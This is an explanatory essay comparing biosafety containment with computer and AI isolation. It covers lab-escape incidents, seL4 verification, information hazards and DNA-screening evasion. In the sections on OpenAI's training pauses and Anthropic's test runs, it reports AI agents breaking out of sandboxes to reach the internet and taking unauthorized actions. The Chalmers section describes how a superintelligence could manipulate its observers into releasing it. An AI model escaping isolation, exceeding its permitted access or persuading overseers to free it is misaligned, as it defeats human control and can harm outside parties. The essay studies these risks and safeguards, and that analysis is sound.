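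Many simulations would not need conscious inhabitants. A model of how nuclear war affects the food supply can treat people as numbers, and a 2022 study of this kind estimated that five billion would die in a large war between the United States and Russia. Consciousness is harder to rule out when a simulation is meant to study motives, because the more closely a program reproduces the workings of a human brain, the more reason there is to think that it feels something. Saad suggests that some experiments could use simulated subjects that are unconscious or have only pleasant experiences. That might work for a drug trial, but subjects who had only pleasant experiences would not represent the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual well.

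## How isolation works and how often it has failed

A simulation can only reveal what its modellers put in, so people who want to know how a virus or a program behaves eventually have to handle the real one. Isolation is supposed to stop it from escaping while they do. Biologists have isolated dangerous pathogens for decades, and their accidents are the best evidence of how often a serious attempt at containment fails. Computer scientists have less evidence of failures, but for one small program they have a mathematical proof that the barrier works as specified, which biologists lack.

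### The layers of a high-containment laboratory

Biosafety standards sort laboratories into four levels. Level 1 is for organisms that rarely harm healthy people. Level 3 is for pathogens that cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Level 4 is for pathogens such as the Ebola virus, which often kill and may have no vaccine or treatment. Laboratories at the higher levels have several barriers, one outside another.

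The innermost barrier is usually a biosafety cabinet, an enclosed workbench with an opening at the front. Air flows in through the opening, away from the researcher's face, and leaves through a filter that catches at least 99.97 per cent of particles 0.3 micrometres across, roughly the hardest size to catch. Researchers need the cabinet because routine jobs such as pipetting can produce a mist of infectious droplets too fine to see. The cabinet dates from 1958, according to *A Review of Accidental Aerosol Generation in Laboratories and Laboratory-associated Infections*, and it is still often unclear which procedures produce such mists.

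In many level 4 laboratories, staff also wear a full-body suit that receives clean air through a hose. The pressure inside the suit is higher than in the room, so air blows out through any small tear instead of leaking in. Staff disinfect the suit in a chemical shower before taking it off.

Fans keep the air pressure in the room below that in the corridor, so air leaks inwards, and the airlock doors cannot both be open at once. Outgoing air passes through filters, often two in a row at level 4. If each filter let through 0.03 per cent of particles and the two filters worked independently, the pair would let through about one in 11 million.

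Staff sterilize solid waste with pressurized steam and use heat or chemicals to kill any organisms in the wastewater before it reaches the sewer.

Staff rules cover risks that the equipment cannot control. They typically require people to be trained and to report accidents and fevers, and they restrict the use of needles. Reporting is especially important because a researcher who is unknowingly infected can carry a virus home despite the filters, airlock and waste treatment.

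### Smallpox, SARS and foot-and-mouth disease

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, fell ill with smallpox, which had stopped spreading naturally the year before. Doctors took about two weeks to recognize the disease, and she died in September. Parker worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, but she apparently never went in. How the virus reached her is still conjecture, according to Manheim and Lewis (2022) in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*.

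The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, but later that year a student in a biosafety level 3 laboratory in Singapore and a researcher in a level 4 laboratory in Taiwan caught the virus. Manheim and Lewis list no further cases from either laboratory. In Beijing in 2004, two infected researchers started a chain of infections that reached six or eleven other people, depending on the source, and the mother of one researcher died. Manheim and Lewis describe the Beijing laboratory as level 2, while *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* attributes four Chinese infections to a single level 3 laboratory and dates them to 2003.

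In 2007 the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in cattle and other hoofed animals escaped from a site at Pirbright in southern England. One of the laboratories there treated its waste water with citric acid, which was known not to disinfect it fully, so the water still needed the strictest containment until its final treatment. Nobody had properly inspected or maintained the ageing pipes that carried it, and an independent review concluded that they had very likely leaked. The outbreak led to the slaughter of herds at four sites and months of restrictions on British meat exports.

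Poor maintenance also contributed to a far deadlier release, at a Soviet bioweapons plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Workers had removed a filter for cleaning, and because of a miscommunication, anthrax escaped while the filter was missing. More than 100 people died.

New equipment can introduce its own risks. In 2006 a professor at Texas A&M University invented a supposedly "foolproof" chamber for experiments with airborne pathogens, and a researcher caught *Brucella* while cleaning it. The same chamber was involved in exposures at two other universities that year. In other cases nobody seems to have done anything wrong. In 2011 a mosquito in an Australian laboratory gave a researcher dengue despite the researcher wearing proper protective equipment.

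### Counting the incidents

Manheim and Lewis found 71 incidents between 1975 and 2016, including a few deliberate attacks. They counted only incidents involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. Their search was not systematic. They drew on earlier reviews, books, press articles, government reports, and documents that the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, had obtained from American universities.

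They treat the total as a lower bound. An earlier review of papers in PubMed had found only three of the 71, and universities answered only a fraction of the Sunshine Project's requests for records from 2003 to 2006. Those requests help explain why so many known incidents come from those years and from the United States.

A worker may keep quiet about an accident for fear of blame, a laboratory for fear of losing its funding, and a government to avoid embarrassment. Secret programmes report even less. The American bioweapons programme had 423 infections between 1943 and 1969, a figure that became public only decades later. Some infections go unnoticed even by the infected person until a routine blood test finds antibodies.

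*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a broader study of the years 2000 to 2021, which found 309 incidents, eight of them fatal. The study attributed 69.3 per cent of the incidents to procedural errors by laboratory staff. However, *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* notes that in many cases the cause is unknown.

Canada has some of the best data because its law requires laboratories to report incidents. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counted 928 reports from 2016 to 2022, of which 361 were confirmed exposures, or about 52 a year. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,058 people exposed between 2016 and 2024 and found that 96.6 per cent did not develop an infection, while about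 36 people did.

Manheim and Lewis list one Canadian incident in four decades, while *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections. Much of the difference comes from scope, since the Canadian reporting system also covers common bacteria, and *Salmonella* and *E. coli* accounted for six of the nine. But the difference also suggests how much goes unrecorded where nobody has to report. Most of the people infected were highly educated and had years of experience, so inexperience does not explain the infections.

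### Many laboratories over many years

Many experts consider the risk of an escape low where regulators are strict, and they are probably right about any single laboratory. But small yearly chances of an escape add up across many laboratories and years.

Suppose that 1,000 laboratories work with pathogens that could cause a global epidemic. Each laboratory has a one in 1,000 chance per year of letting a pathogen escape, and one escape in 1,000 starts an epidemic. Each laboratory then has a one in a million chance per year of starting an epidemic, and the combined risk from all 1,000 over 50 years is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5 per cent. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative.

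| Laboratories | Yearly chance of an escape from each | Share of escapes that start an epidemic | Risk of an epidemic over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

The last two rows show why under-reporting affects some risk estimates more than others. If the true number of escapes is ten times the reported number, but none of the unreported ones started an epidemic, then the share that start one is also ten times smaller and the total risk is unchanged. But an estimate that combines the escape rate from incident reports with the chance of an epidemic from a separate model of how the virus spreads will be too low by a factor of ten. Under-reporting also prevents other laboratories from learning from near misses.

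A failure of isolation may have caused the global H1N1 influenza epidemic of 1977, which infected millions of people. Manheim and Lewis say human action almost certainly introduced the virus, but they do not settle whether the source was a laboratory accident, weapons research or a vaccine trial.

A pathogen that could end civilization would call for a much lower rate. To keep the total risk from 1,000 laboratories to 1 per cent over a century, each would need a yearly chance of failure of no more than about one in 10 million. Proving this with 95 per cent confidence from a clean record alone would take about 30 million laboratory-years, which is 30,000 years for 1,000 laboratories. Nobody can establish by experience that a laboratory is safe enough for such a pathogen, so the case for its safety would have to rest on an argument about how the barriers work.

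### Isolation inside a computer

Computers also have layers of isolation. An operating system gives each running program, or process, its own area of memory, and the hardware stops it from reading or changing another process's memory. To open a file or send a message, a process must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the machine.

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs beneath the virtual machines and divides the real processors and memory among them. A fault in one virtual machine normally doesn't affect the others.

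Both arrangements depend on the kernel or hypervisor underneath, where a mistake can undo the separation between all the programs above it. General-purpose kernels contain millions of lines of code, too many for anyone to be confident that they contain no serious mistake. Ivan Anokhin's proposed virtual civilization would depend on its host in the same way.

Physically disconnecting a computer from every network removes much of this dependence on software. But people still have to bring in data and take out results, and every transfer is a temporary connection. Disconnection also makes the computer much less useful, which creates constant pressure to make exceptions.

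A program can leak data even when the obvious routes out are controlled. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, in which a customer lets someone else's program work on private data and wants to be sure that it passes none of the data on, even to the program's owner. The operating system can block files and messages, but a running program also has side effects that others can observe, such as the load it puts on the machine. Lampson called routes that nobody intended for communication "covert channels". Complete confinement would require finding every such effect and making it independent of the private data. Users also have to leave one channel open if they want the program to return an answer.

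### What the seL4 proof establishes

The seL4 kernel is small enough for mathematicians to have verified it. It has about 8,700 lines of C code and 600 of assembly code, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). It keeps programs apart, passes messages between them, and leaves most other jobs to software that runs on top of it.

seL4's developers wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, by 2009 they had proved functional correctness, meaning that the C code behaves exactly as specified. They used a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL to check the proof. Later they proved, for some processors, that the machine code matches the C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler that translates one into the other. Heiser (2026) points out that the usual compiler has hundreds of thousands of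 lines of code and is probably buggy.

Finally, they proved that the specification provides security, meaning that a program cannot change data without permission (integrity), learn information without permission (confidentiality) or deny other programs the resources they are entitled to (availability).

The confidentiality proof relies on a property called noninterference. If program A has no permitted route to program B, then changing a secret in A, and nothing else, must not change anything B can observe. The seL4 proof uses a variant that allows information to travel by approved routes. For example, A might be allowed to send data to an encryption program, and that program to send data to the network, while A has no direct access to the network.

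This solves part of Lampson's problem, subject to some important assumptions:

- **Hardware.** The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware, that it behaves as the formal model predicts and that it runs within its operating conditions. seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* also lists some assembly code and the code that starts the machine.
- **Timing.** The confidentiality proof covers information that programs could pass through data stored in the kernel. It does not cover information that leaks through how long operations take. Programs on one processor share parts of the hardware, so one can affect how fast another runs.
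- **Configuration.** The proofs apply only to particular combinations of processor and settings. None of them covers the hardware unit that controls which memory an attached device can reach, according to seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*. The kernel also enforces whatever permissions people give it, so an administrator who mistakenly grants a program network access has let it out without breaking the proof.

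In Ord and colleagues' formula, the proof reduces the chance of a prohibited leak to zero if its assumptions hold. All the remaining risk comes from the chance that one of them is false. The proof is still an advance, because people can list its assumptions and check them one by one, which they can't do with everything that might go wrong with a building's equipment and staff.

The seL4 proofs now cover more hardware. The seL4 Foundation announced that in 2026 Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, following earlier proofs of functional correctness and integrity. The proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks is still unfinished. Researchers at the University of New South Wales have built mechanisms, called "time protection", to stop these leaks, but verifying them requires proving which memory addresses the kernel touches. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched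 Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) addresses that requirement. Sison was still working on obstacles to the proof in June 2026, as described in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026).

*Formalization of security* (2026) describes another proof of isolation, which shows that virtual machines cannot reach each other's memory. The proof accounts for the effects of caches, which are small stores of recently used data. Unlike the seL4 proof, which applies to the code that runs, it applies to a model of virtualization.

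The main obstacle to verifying larger systems has been writing proofs by hand, and AI may reduce that work. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) used language models to prove theorems about seL4. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel, with a logic that also covers the hardware. A proof assistant checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so people do not have to trust the AI's reasoning, but they still have to make sure that the theorem describes the protection they want.

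### The pause at OpenAI

The systems that train advanced AI models are far larger than seL4, and no proof like seL4's covers them. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI training environment gained limited, unauthorized internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. This was the company's second pause in less than three months, and it followed a more serious breach in July (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

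On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of AI capability can bring behaviour nobody predicted.

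OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out the fuller reorganization, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarized it in detail. OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to the public. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers the safeguards as well as the model.

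During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think that training a model to behave well is enough to prevent harm. During frontier training, a sandbox limits what each model can do, a virtual machine separates it from the underlying computer, and a further boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI's strongest models test these barriers continually. Monitors check all output from frontier models, and a job should stop automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet.

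OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping research jobs, so researchers do not need to build a stop function into each program they write. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system itself goes down, a design engineers call "failing closed."

Human review alone would be too slow for work on this scale. In one case OpenAI describes, 10,000 agents worked together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. During training, models also take huge numbers of actions that no person examines individually.

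The strictest isolation ends when OpenAI's staff start using a model in their ordinary work, a step that virus research does not normally have to plan for. The model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and from then on relies more on the model's own behaviour, automated filters and monitoring.

OpenAI has changed its disclosure rules too. Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and if people disagree, an internal safety group decides. The company also says it looks for incidents without waiting for reports. These measures address some of the incentives that keep laboratory accidents secret, although the company still makes the final decision.

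### Leaks, detection and recall

Leak rates in the two fields are hard to compare because they have different denominators. Canada counts exposures of people in licensed laboratories per year, while one of the few available rates for AI is per test run. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three breaches of isolation. That is about one breach in 47,000 runs, but with only three breaches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly one in 16,000 to one in 230,000.

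Even a low breach rate per run can make a breach likely over many runs. If every run carried the same independent risk of one in 47,000, then 100,000 runs would have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one breach. The runs were probably not independent, because the article attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments, and one bad setting can affect many runs. The rate also does not establish whether isolation would meet the target of letting through no more than about one attempt in 8,000, because nobody knows how many of the 141,000 runs included an attempt to get out.

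Computers can detect a leak much faster than laboratories can. An infected person may feel well for days, and even after symptoms begin, doctors may not suspect a rare disease. At OpenAI on 20 September, an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the job did not stop automatically as intended. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A 35-second stop would have made a large difference if someone had ordered it promptly.

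Fast detection also requires someone to be watching for the right thing. The companies affected by two of the Anthropic breaches noticed nothing unusual until Anthropic told them. After its July breach, OpenAI acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which its agents had taken unauthorized actions on the internet, according to Kahn. Detailed computer logs make it possible to find such incidents afterward. Biologists investigating the 1977 influenza had much less evidence, and the possible link to vaccine trials emerged only decades later.

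Laboratories can sometimes recall a pathogen before it infects anyone. In 2004 and 2005 a testing programme sent samples of H2N2 influenza to thousands of laboratories around the world. The organizers knew where the samples had gone, so they could recall them, and there were no known infections. Once people are infected, the authorities can only try to stop the spread. After a Soviet weapons test released smallpox near the Aral Sea in 1971, Soviet authorities quarantined thousands of people, closed a city to traffic and vaccinated more than 50,000 people to prevent a large epidemic.

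Operators can stop a program almost instantly on machines they control. On other machines, they must first find every copy and then get the owners' cooperation. A program can copy itself far faster than a virus can spread from person to person, so a delay of hours could matter as much as a delay of weeks in an epidemic. Stopping the program also does not undo what it has already done, such as changing another company's records or sending out private data.

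## The knowledge that comes out of contained research

Virologists and AI developers build sealed environments to produce results that people outside can use. An environment that let nothing out would be perfectly safe, but nobody would have a reason to run it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers worked out what this means for artificial intelligence. His argument also applies to other technologies, particularly those that are dangerous once someone knows how to make them.

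### A virtual world with no leaks

Chalmers was writing about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design more intelligent successors, which design still more intelligent ones. This might lead to a superintelligence, a system as far beyond the cleverest people as people are beyond mice. Chalmers thought people should check that such systems were benign before letting them act in the physical world. He proposed creating them in virtual worlds, where they could act freely without directly affecting anything outside. Their creators could watch them in many environments, and would write the laws of each world so that no action inside it could let them escape.

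He called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity" and sounded confident about it in a 2009 talk. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about the talk, he expected superintelligence to emerge from simulated evolution in an accelerated virtual world, and thought this was also the safest route because people could control the effects. By 2010 he had concluded that a truly leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless.

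An AI system is useful only if it affects people, who must at least observe it. Observing it brings information out of the virtual world, and that information can change what the observers do. They might let the system out, since they will presumably have kept a way to connect it to the internet or to a robot. A system that could talk to them might promise to cure diseases or end poverty, and a superintelligence that understood human psychology could work out which promises would persuade them to do so.

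A superintelligence with access to human writing could learn how people think, then behave in ways that led its observers to release it, even if they refused to talk to it. Its creators would therefore have to stop information from leaking into the virtual world as well as out. Some would still leak in, because the world's inhabitants could draw conclusions from how it was designed. Chalmers recommended removing quirks and any hint that the world had a designer, but he expected a superintelligence to find clues that its creators had missed. Today's language models are very far from being isolated in this way, since they learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

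Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. He still recommended virtual worlds for earlier systems at or somewhat above human level. If the creators built no exits into these worlds and did not communicate with the systems inside, people could probably study the systems, at least initially, without giving them any control over the physical world. He thought this was almost certainly safer than starting with AI in physical bodies, which could injure people and compete with them for space and energy.

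If the early systems seemed benign, their creators could remove the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later physical action. Otherwise, they could keep the systems isolated or slow the simulation down. Chalmers was reluctant to recommend switching the simulation off, which he thought would be a form of genocide if its inhabitants were conscious.

Chalmers did not retreat from any of this in *The Singularity*, his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had connected the leakproof world with Lampson's confinement problem and argued that people should never release a confined AI, even if they had reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed, because he thought someone would probably build an unconfined system eventually and it would be better if the first one were benign.

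He also wrote that the danger of leakage is greatest when someone is observing the simulation. Superintelligent researchers might run millions of simulated universes unattended and only gather statistics at the end. Much less information would come out that way, but with some technologies a very small amount is enough to cause a disaster.

### When the result is the danger

Chalmers worried about an agent escaping, but with a black ball, people often need to contain a design or an insight, which researchers will remember when they leave the laboratory. For example, anyone who learned the recipe for Bostrom's "easy nukes" in a sealed laboratory would still know it outside.

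Designs can also be very small. A computer needs two bits to store each letter of DNA, so a 1,000-letter gene takes up 250 bytes and would fit into two text messages. And nobody can take back an idea the way the organizers of the testing programme recalled their H2N2 influenza samples. Researchers use the term "information hazard" for true information that could cause harm if it spread.

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed how easily ordinary research can produce such information. Some of them worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to discover drugs. Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) explains that conference organizers had asked the company for a presentation on how people might misuse such AI, which it was preparing at the time. When the researchers set their model to reward toxicity, it produced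 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours.

The molecules existed only as computer records, and their toxicity was a prediction. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) considers the alarm about the experiment unreasonable and points out that the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. He has a point about the alarm, since some predictions were probably wrong and anyone who wanted to use a molecule would still have to make it.

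The experiment could create a danger without anything escaping containment. If the researchers had used a computer with no network connection, the list would have been just as dangerous to hand to someone else. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the experiment closely resembled the company's everyday work, so a guard watching for unusual activity might not have noticed it. Saad warns that people who design and use research simulations tend to underestimate how others could misuse them.

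Publication also created a risk, because the researchers could not warn companies publicly without also telling everyone else that the method worked and took little effort. They wrote that they had "crossed a grey moral boundary". King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls the paper a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies, and Filippa Lentzos, a co-author of the paper, hoped it would help governments develop policy.

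### Redesigned toxins and DNA screening

Researchers can prepare a defence against some hazards before they publish. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a sequence could produce a dangerous protein. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began investigating whether AI could redesign toxins so that the software no longer recognized them. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported that AI could do this, and that the team had helped to fix the problem.

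The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that in an early test, Jake Beal ran his team's screening program on 10,000 redesigned versions of a toxin and it caught almost none. The full study covered 72 proteins and more than 70,000 DNA sequences, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Before the fix, one program flagged about 23 per cent of the redesigned toxins.

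Sources give different detection rates after the fix. eWeek reports an average of 72 per cent, apparently for all the redesigned sequences. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint of the study, gives an average of 97 per cent for the sequences that computer analysis rated as more likely to work. The second figure is more relevant to safety, because missing a sequence that produces a useless protein does no harm, but it depends on that analysis being right. The team never made the proteins, so Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* cautions that it is unclear whether they would have worked.

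Screening with a 3 per cent miss rate lets through about one attempt in 33. If anyone on Earth could order a black ball, safeguards might have to miss no more than one attempt in 8,000, and screening would need a lot of help from other barriers to achieve that. Its performance against real attackers is hard to judge because there have been so few. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins.

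In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four updated programs against another way of disguising an order. Two performed well without further changes, and the other two improved in newer versions. They also cite a laboratory study with harmless proteins, which suggested that current AI design tools may be unable to make a protein that both works and evades the updated software. But they expect the current kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. They want programs that can predict what a sequence does, but none is ready for everyday use.

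Microsoft's researchers kept their discovery secret while they worked on a patch, as computer security researchers often do when they find a flaw. When they showed their early findings to Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, he told them they probably should not distribute the paper. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says the team spent ten months developing the patch and distributing it to DNA companies around the world.

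The delay was worthwhile because knowing how to evade the old software was much less useful once companies had installed the patch. Researchers who discovered a black ball might never be able to publish safely, because if there were no defence against the technology, keeping it secret for ten months would only postpone the danger by ten months.

### A map of dangerous technologies

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues for identifying "black balls", Bostrom's term for technologies that threaten civilization, long before anyone develops them, presumably so that they can be avoided. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as a nearly random process, like drawing balls from an urn, and considers how to control technologies only after they appear. Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, similar to the "tech trees" in strategy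 games, which show what players must invent before they can invent something else. Analysts would then mark the branches that lead to black balls.

Bostrom had called a general policy of giving up dangerous technologies "exceedingly unpromising". Ćirković compares this view to despairing over a broken-down car because it has tens of thousands of parts. A good mechanic has a mental map of what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail, without knowing the specifications of every part. Ćirković thinks technology can be mapped in the same way because engineers develop it in steps they can explain, usually starting from something that already exists. For far-off technologies, he would use exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics allows and what people could plausibly build one day. Analysts could combine the results with patent searches, surveys of experts and computer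 models.

Ćirković considers the objection that drawing the map is too complex, because a technology that nobody has predicted probably has only weak links to existing knowledge, and some of the worst dangers might come from how a technology changes society. He replies that experts have often called things impossible shortly before someone did them, as when Orville Wright said that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. Such examples are a reason not to dismiss the map, but he concedes that they do not show that anyone can draw it.

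He does not address the more troubling possibility that the map itself would be an information hazard. He illustrates the idea with Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, in which a character can select any invention from a database and see all the technologies it requires. Such a map would show governments which early steps to watch, but it would also show someone who wanted a black ball which steps to take.

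Suppose that three in every 1,000 technologies are black balls, and that the map marks 90 per cent of them but also marks 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, it would mark about 13, including two or three black balls. Someone searching without the map would examine an average of 333 technologies for each black ball found, compared with fewer than five with the map.

Governments would benefit from the same shortlist, since it is easier to guard 13 technologies than 1,000. But an attacker would need only one of the 13, so governments would have to guard them all. They would also have no warning about the black balls the map had missed.

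Ćirković's own historical account contains some evidence that predictions can speed up a discovery. He notes that Szilard's idea of the chain reaction drew on H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about nuclear war. Wells had no workable design, but he gave Szilard an idea of where to look. One example does not show how large the effect is, and physicists might well have discovered the chain reaction soon afterwards without Wells.

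A less detailed map would be safer to share. It might mark a whole field as dangerous without listing the steps that lead to a weapon. But it would also be less useful, because governments would have to restrict the entire field or work out for themselves which part was dangerous.

Ćirković also suggests that settlements in space would let people test risky technologies far from civilization. The distance would protect Earth from many accidents, but the researchers would presumably still send their results back.

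### What a partial release gives away

People who discover something dangerous can release only part of it. The team behind the DNA-screening study, for example, gave the details only to people they trusted. The team had consulted governments and biosecurity experts, some of whom wanted full publication while others urged restraint. *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for other researchers to reproduce, although one purpose of withholding details was to make the work hard to reproduce.

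In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz describes the eventual compromise. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, holds the sensitive data and software, which the team sorted into tiers by how dangerous they are. Researchers who want access have to say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. Microsoft gave the nonprofit an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and the nonprofit may declassify material once the risk has subsided.

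The published paper still revealed that AI could defeat the screening software and that the necessary design tools were freely available. The rest stays secret only while everyone with access protects it. Suppose 100 people have access to the design of a black ball, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance per year of leaking it, on purpose or by accident. The chance of a leak within ten years is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 per cent. To keep the chance of a leak to 1 per cent over a century, each person's yearly chance would have to be no more than one in a million. A leak could suddenly increase the number of people able to cause a disaster from 100 to millions, though it would not necessarily lead to one.

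Another option is to release only the countermeasures, such as a software patch or a vaccine. These protect people who know nothing about the threat, but they also give clues about it. Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed. A government that stockpiled a vaccine against a disease nobody had would invite questions about what it knew. The ban on nuclear physics in Bostrom's story also gives clues about the danger. For some black balls, the only countermeasure might be to restrict common materials, and the list of restricted materials would reveal most of the recipe.

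The least informative option is to announce only whether a technology is dangerous. Saad's proposal to simulate technologies before building them could work this way, keeping the simulation secret and publishing only the verdict. But people who hear a verdict of "dangerous" learn that the technology is possible and powerful, which may be what they most want to know before spending years on it. When the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, physicists who had never seen a design learned that an atomic bomb would work, and some of them could then try to design one.

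Publishing only the "safe" verdicts would not solve this, because people would notice which technologies had no verdict. With the numbers used for the map, the screeners would publish about 987 verdicts out of 1,000, and each of the 13 remaining technologies would have a 21 per cent chance of being a black ball. If the screeners also withheld 87 safe verdicts at random, that chance would fall to 2.7 per cent, but the world would have to do without 87 harmless technologies or build them without knowing that they were safe.

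A verdict given without reasons is also hard to trust. Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap in the safety argument for Brookhaven's particle collider because the physicists had published their reasoning. A secret look-ahead programme would have to rely on its own staff to find such mistakes, and people who wanted to build a forbidden technology would have only the programme's word that it was dangerous.

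## Limiting computing resources, and what happens when the limiter fails

A dangerous recipe takes up almost no space, so rationing computing power does little to stop it from spreading. Rationing works better against a program that has to multiply before it can do much damage, because every new copy needs memory and processor time. In *Why Civilization Goes Virtual*, Ivan Anokhin relies on this to argue that disasters would be easier to manage in a virtual world, where "you only get what the platform gives you", than in nature, where nothing needs permission.

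That is true only while the resource allocator, the part of the host that gives each program its share, works properly. An error in the allocator can give one program far too much or every program nothing, whereas no programming error can create extra energy in the physical world. Two of Google's worldwide outages began in the systems it uses to ration computing among its many customers.

### How an allocator works

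An allocator links each request for resources to an account and looks up its quota, which is the most processing power, memory, storage or communication the account may use. A meter records the account's current use. If the request would take the account over its quota, the allocator can refuse it or throttle the account, which means running its programs more slowly. Operators can also shut a program down and give its memory to someone else.

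At Google, a system called Service Control does much of this limiting. Google says it checks whether an operation is allowed, and it also collects logs of requests. A separate copy runs in each region, or group of data centres, and reads quotas and other policies from a database there.

Every part of this arrangement can fail. If accounts are easy to open, one program can collect many small quotas. If the meter reads too low, a program can exceed its quota without the allocator detecting it. A shutdown command fails if it has to pass through a system that has crashed.

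### A program that doubles every ten minutes

Suppose a program copies itself, and the number of copies doubles every 10 minutes. Starting from one copy, there are 2^(*t*/10) copies after *t* minutes, or 4,096 after two hours. If the program's account has a quota of 100 copies, growth stops after 10 × log₂(100), or about 66, minutes.

A quota of 1,000 would stop the program after about 100 minutes, since each tenfold increase in the quota gives it only 33 more minutes to grow. A quota's main advantage is that it takes effect even if nobody has noticed a problem. If people had to discover the program themselves and took two hours, they would face about 40 times as many copies.

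The quota depends on accurate, current information. The program can reach about 141 copies before the allocator reacts if the meter is five minutes out of date, and 6,400 if it is an hour out of date. If the program can open new accounts, it needs only 41 of them to run all 4,096 copies without exceeding any quota. To prevent that, the host has to know more about the programs it runs, either by linking every account to a real person or organization or by examining programs to see which are copies of each other.

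Even with a broken allocator, a program on a sealed host cannot outgrow the hardware. If the machines have room for 10,000 copies, growth stops after about 133 minutes, although by then nothing else can run. This limit is an advantage over a self-replicating machine loose in the physical world, which could consume whatever was around it.

A quota limits how much computing power a program can use, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the program is. A program that looks for a flaw in the host, or works out how to make a toxin, might need no more computing power than a video game. Quotas low enough to stop such programs would also prevent most of the activities that are supposed to make a virtual society worth living in.

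### The outage of 12 June 2025

Google's official incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes how an allocator can fail everywhere at once. On 29 May 2025, Google added extra quota checks to Service Control. Engineers released the code one region at a time, which should have revealed any fault before it could affect every region. But the faulty part ran only in response to a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release.

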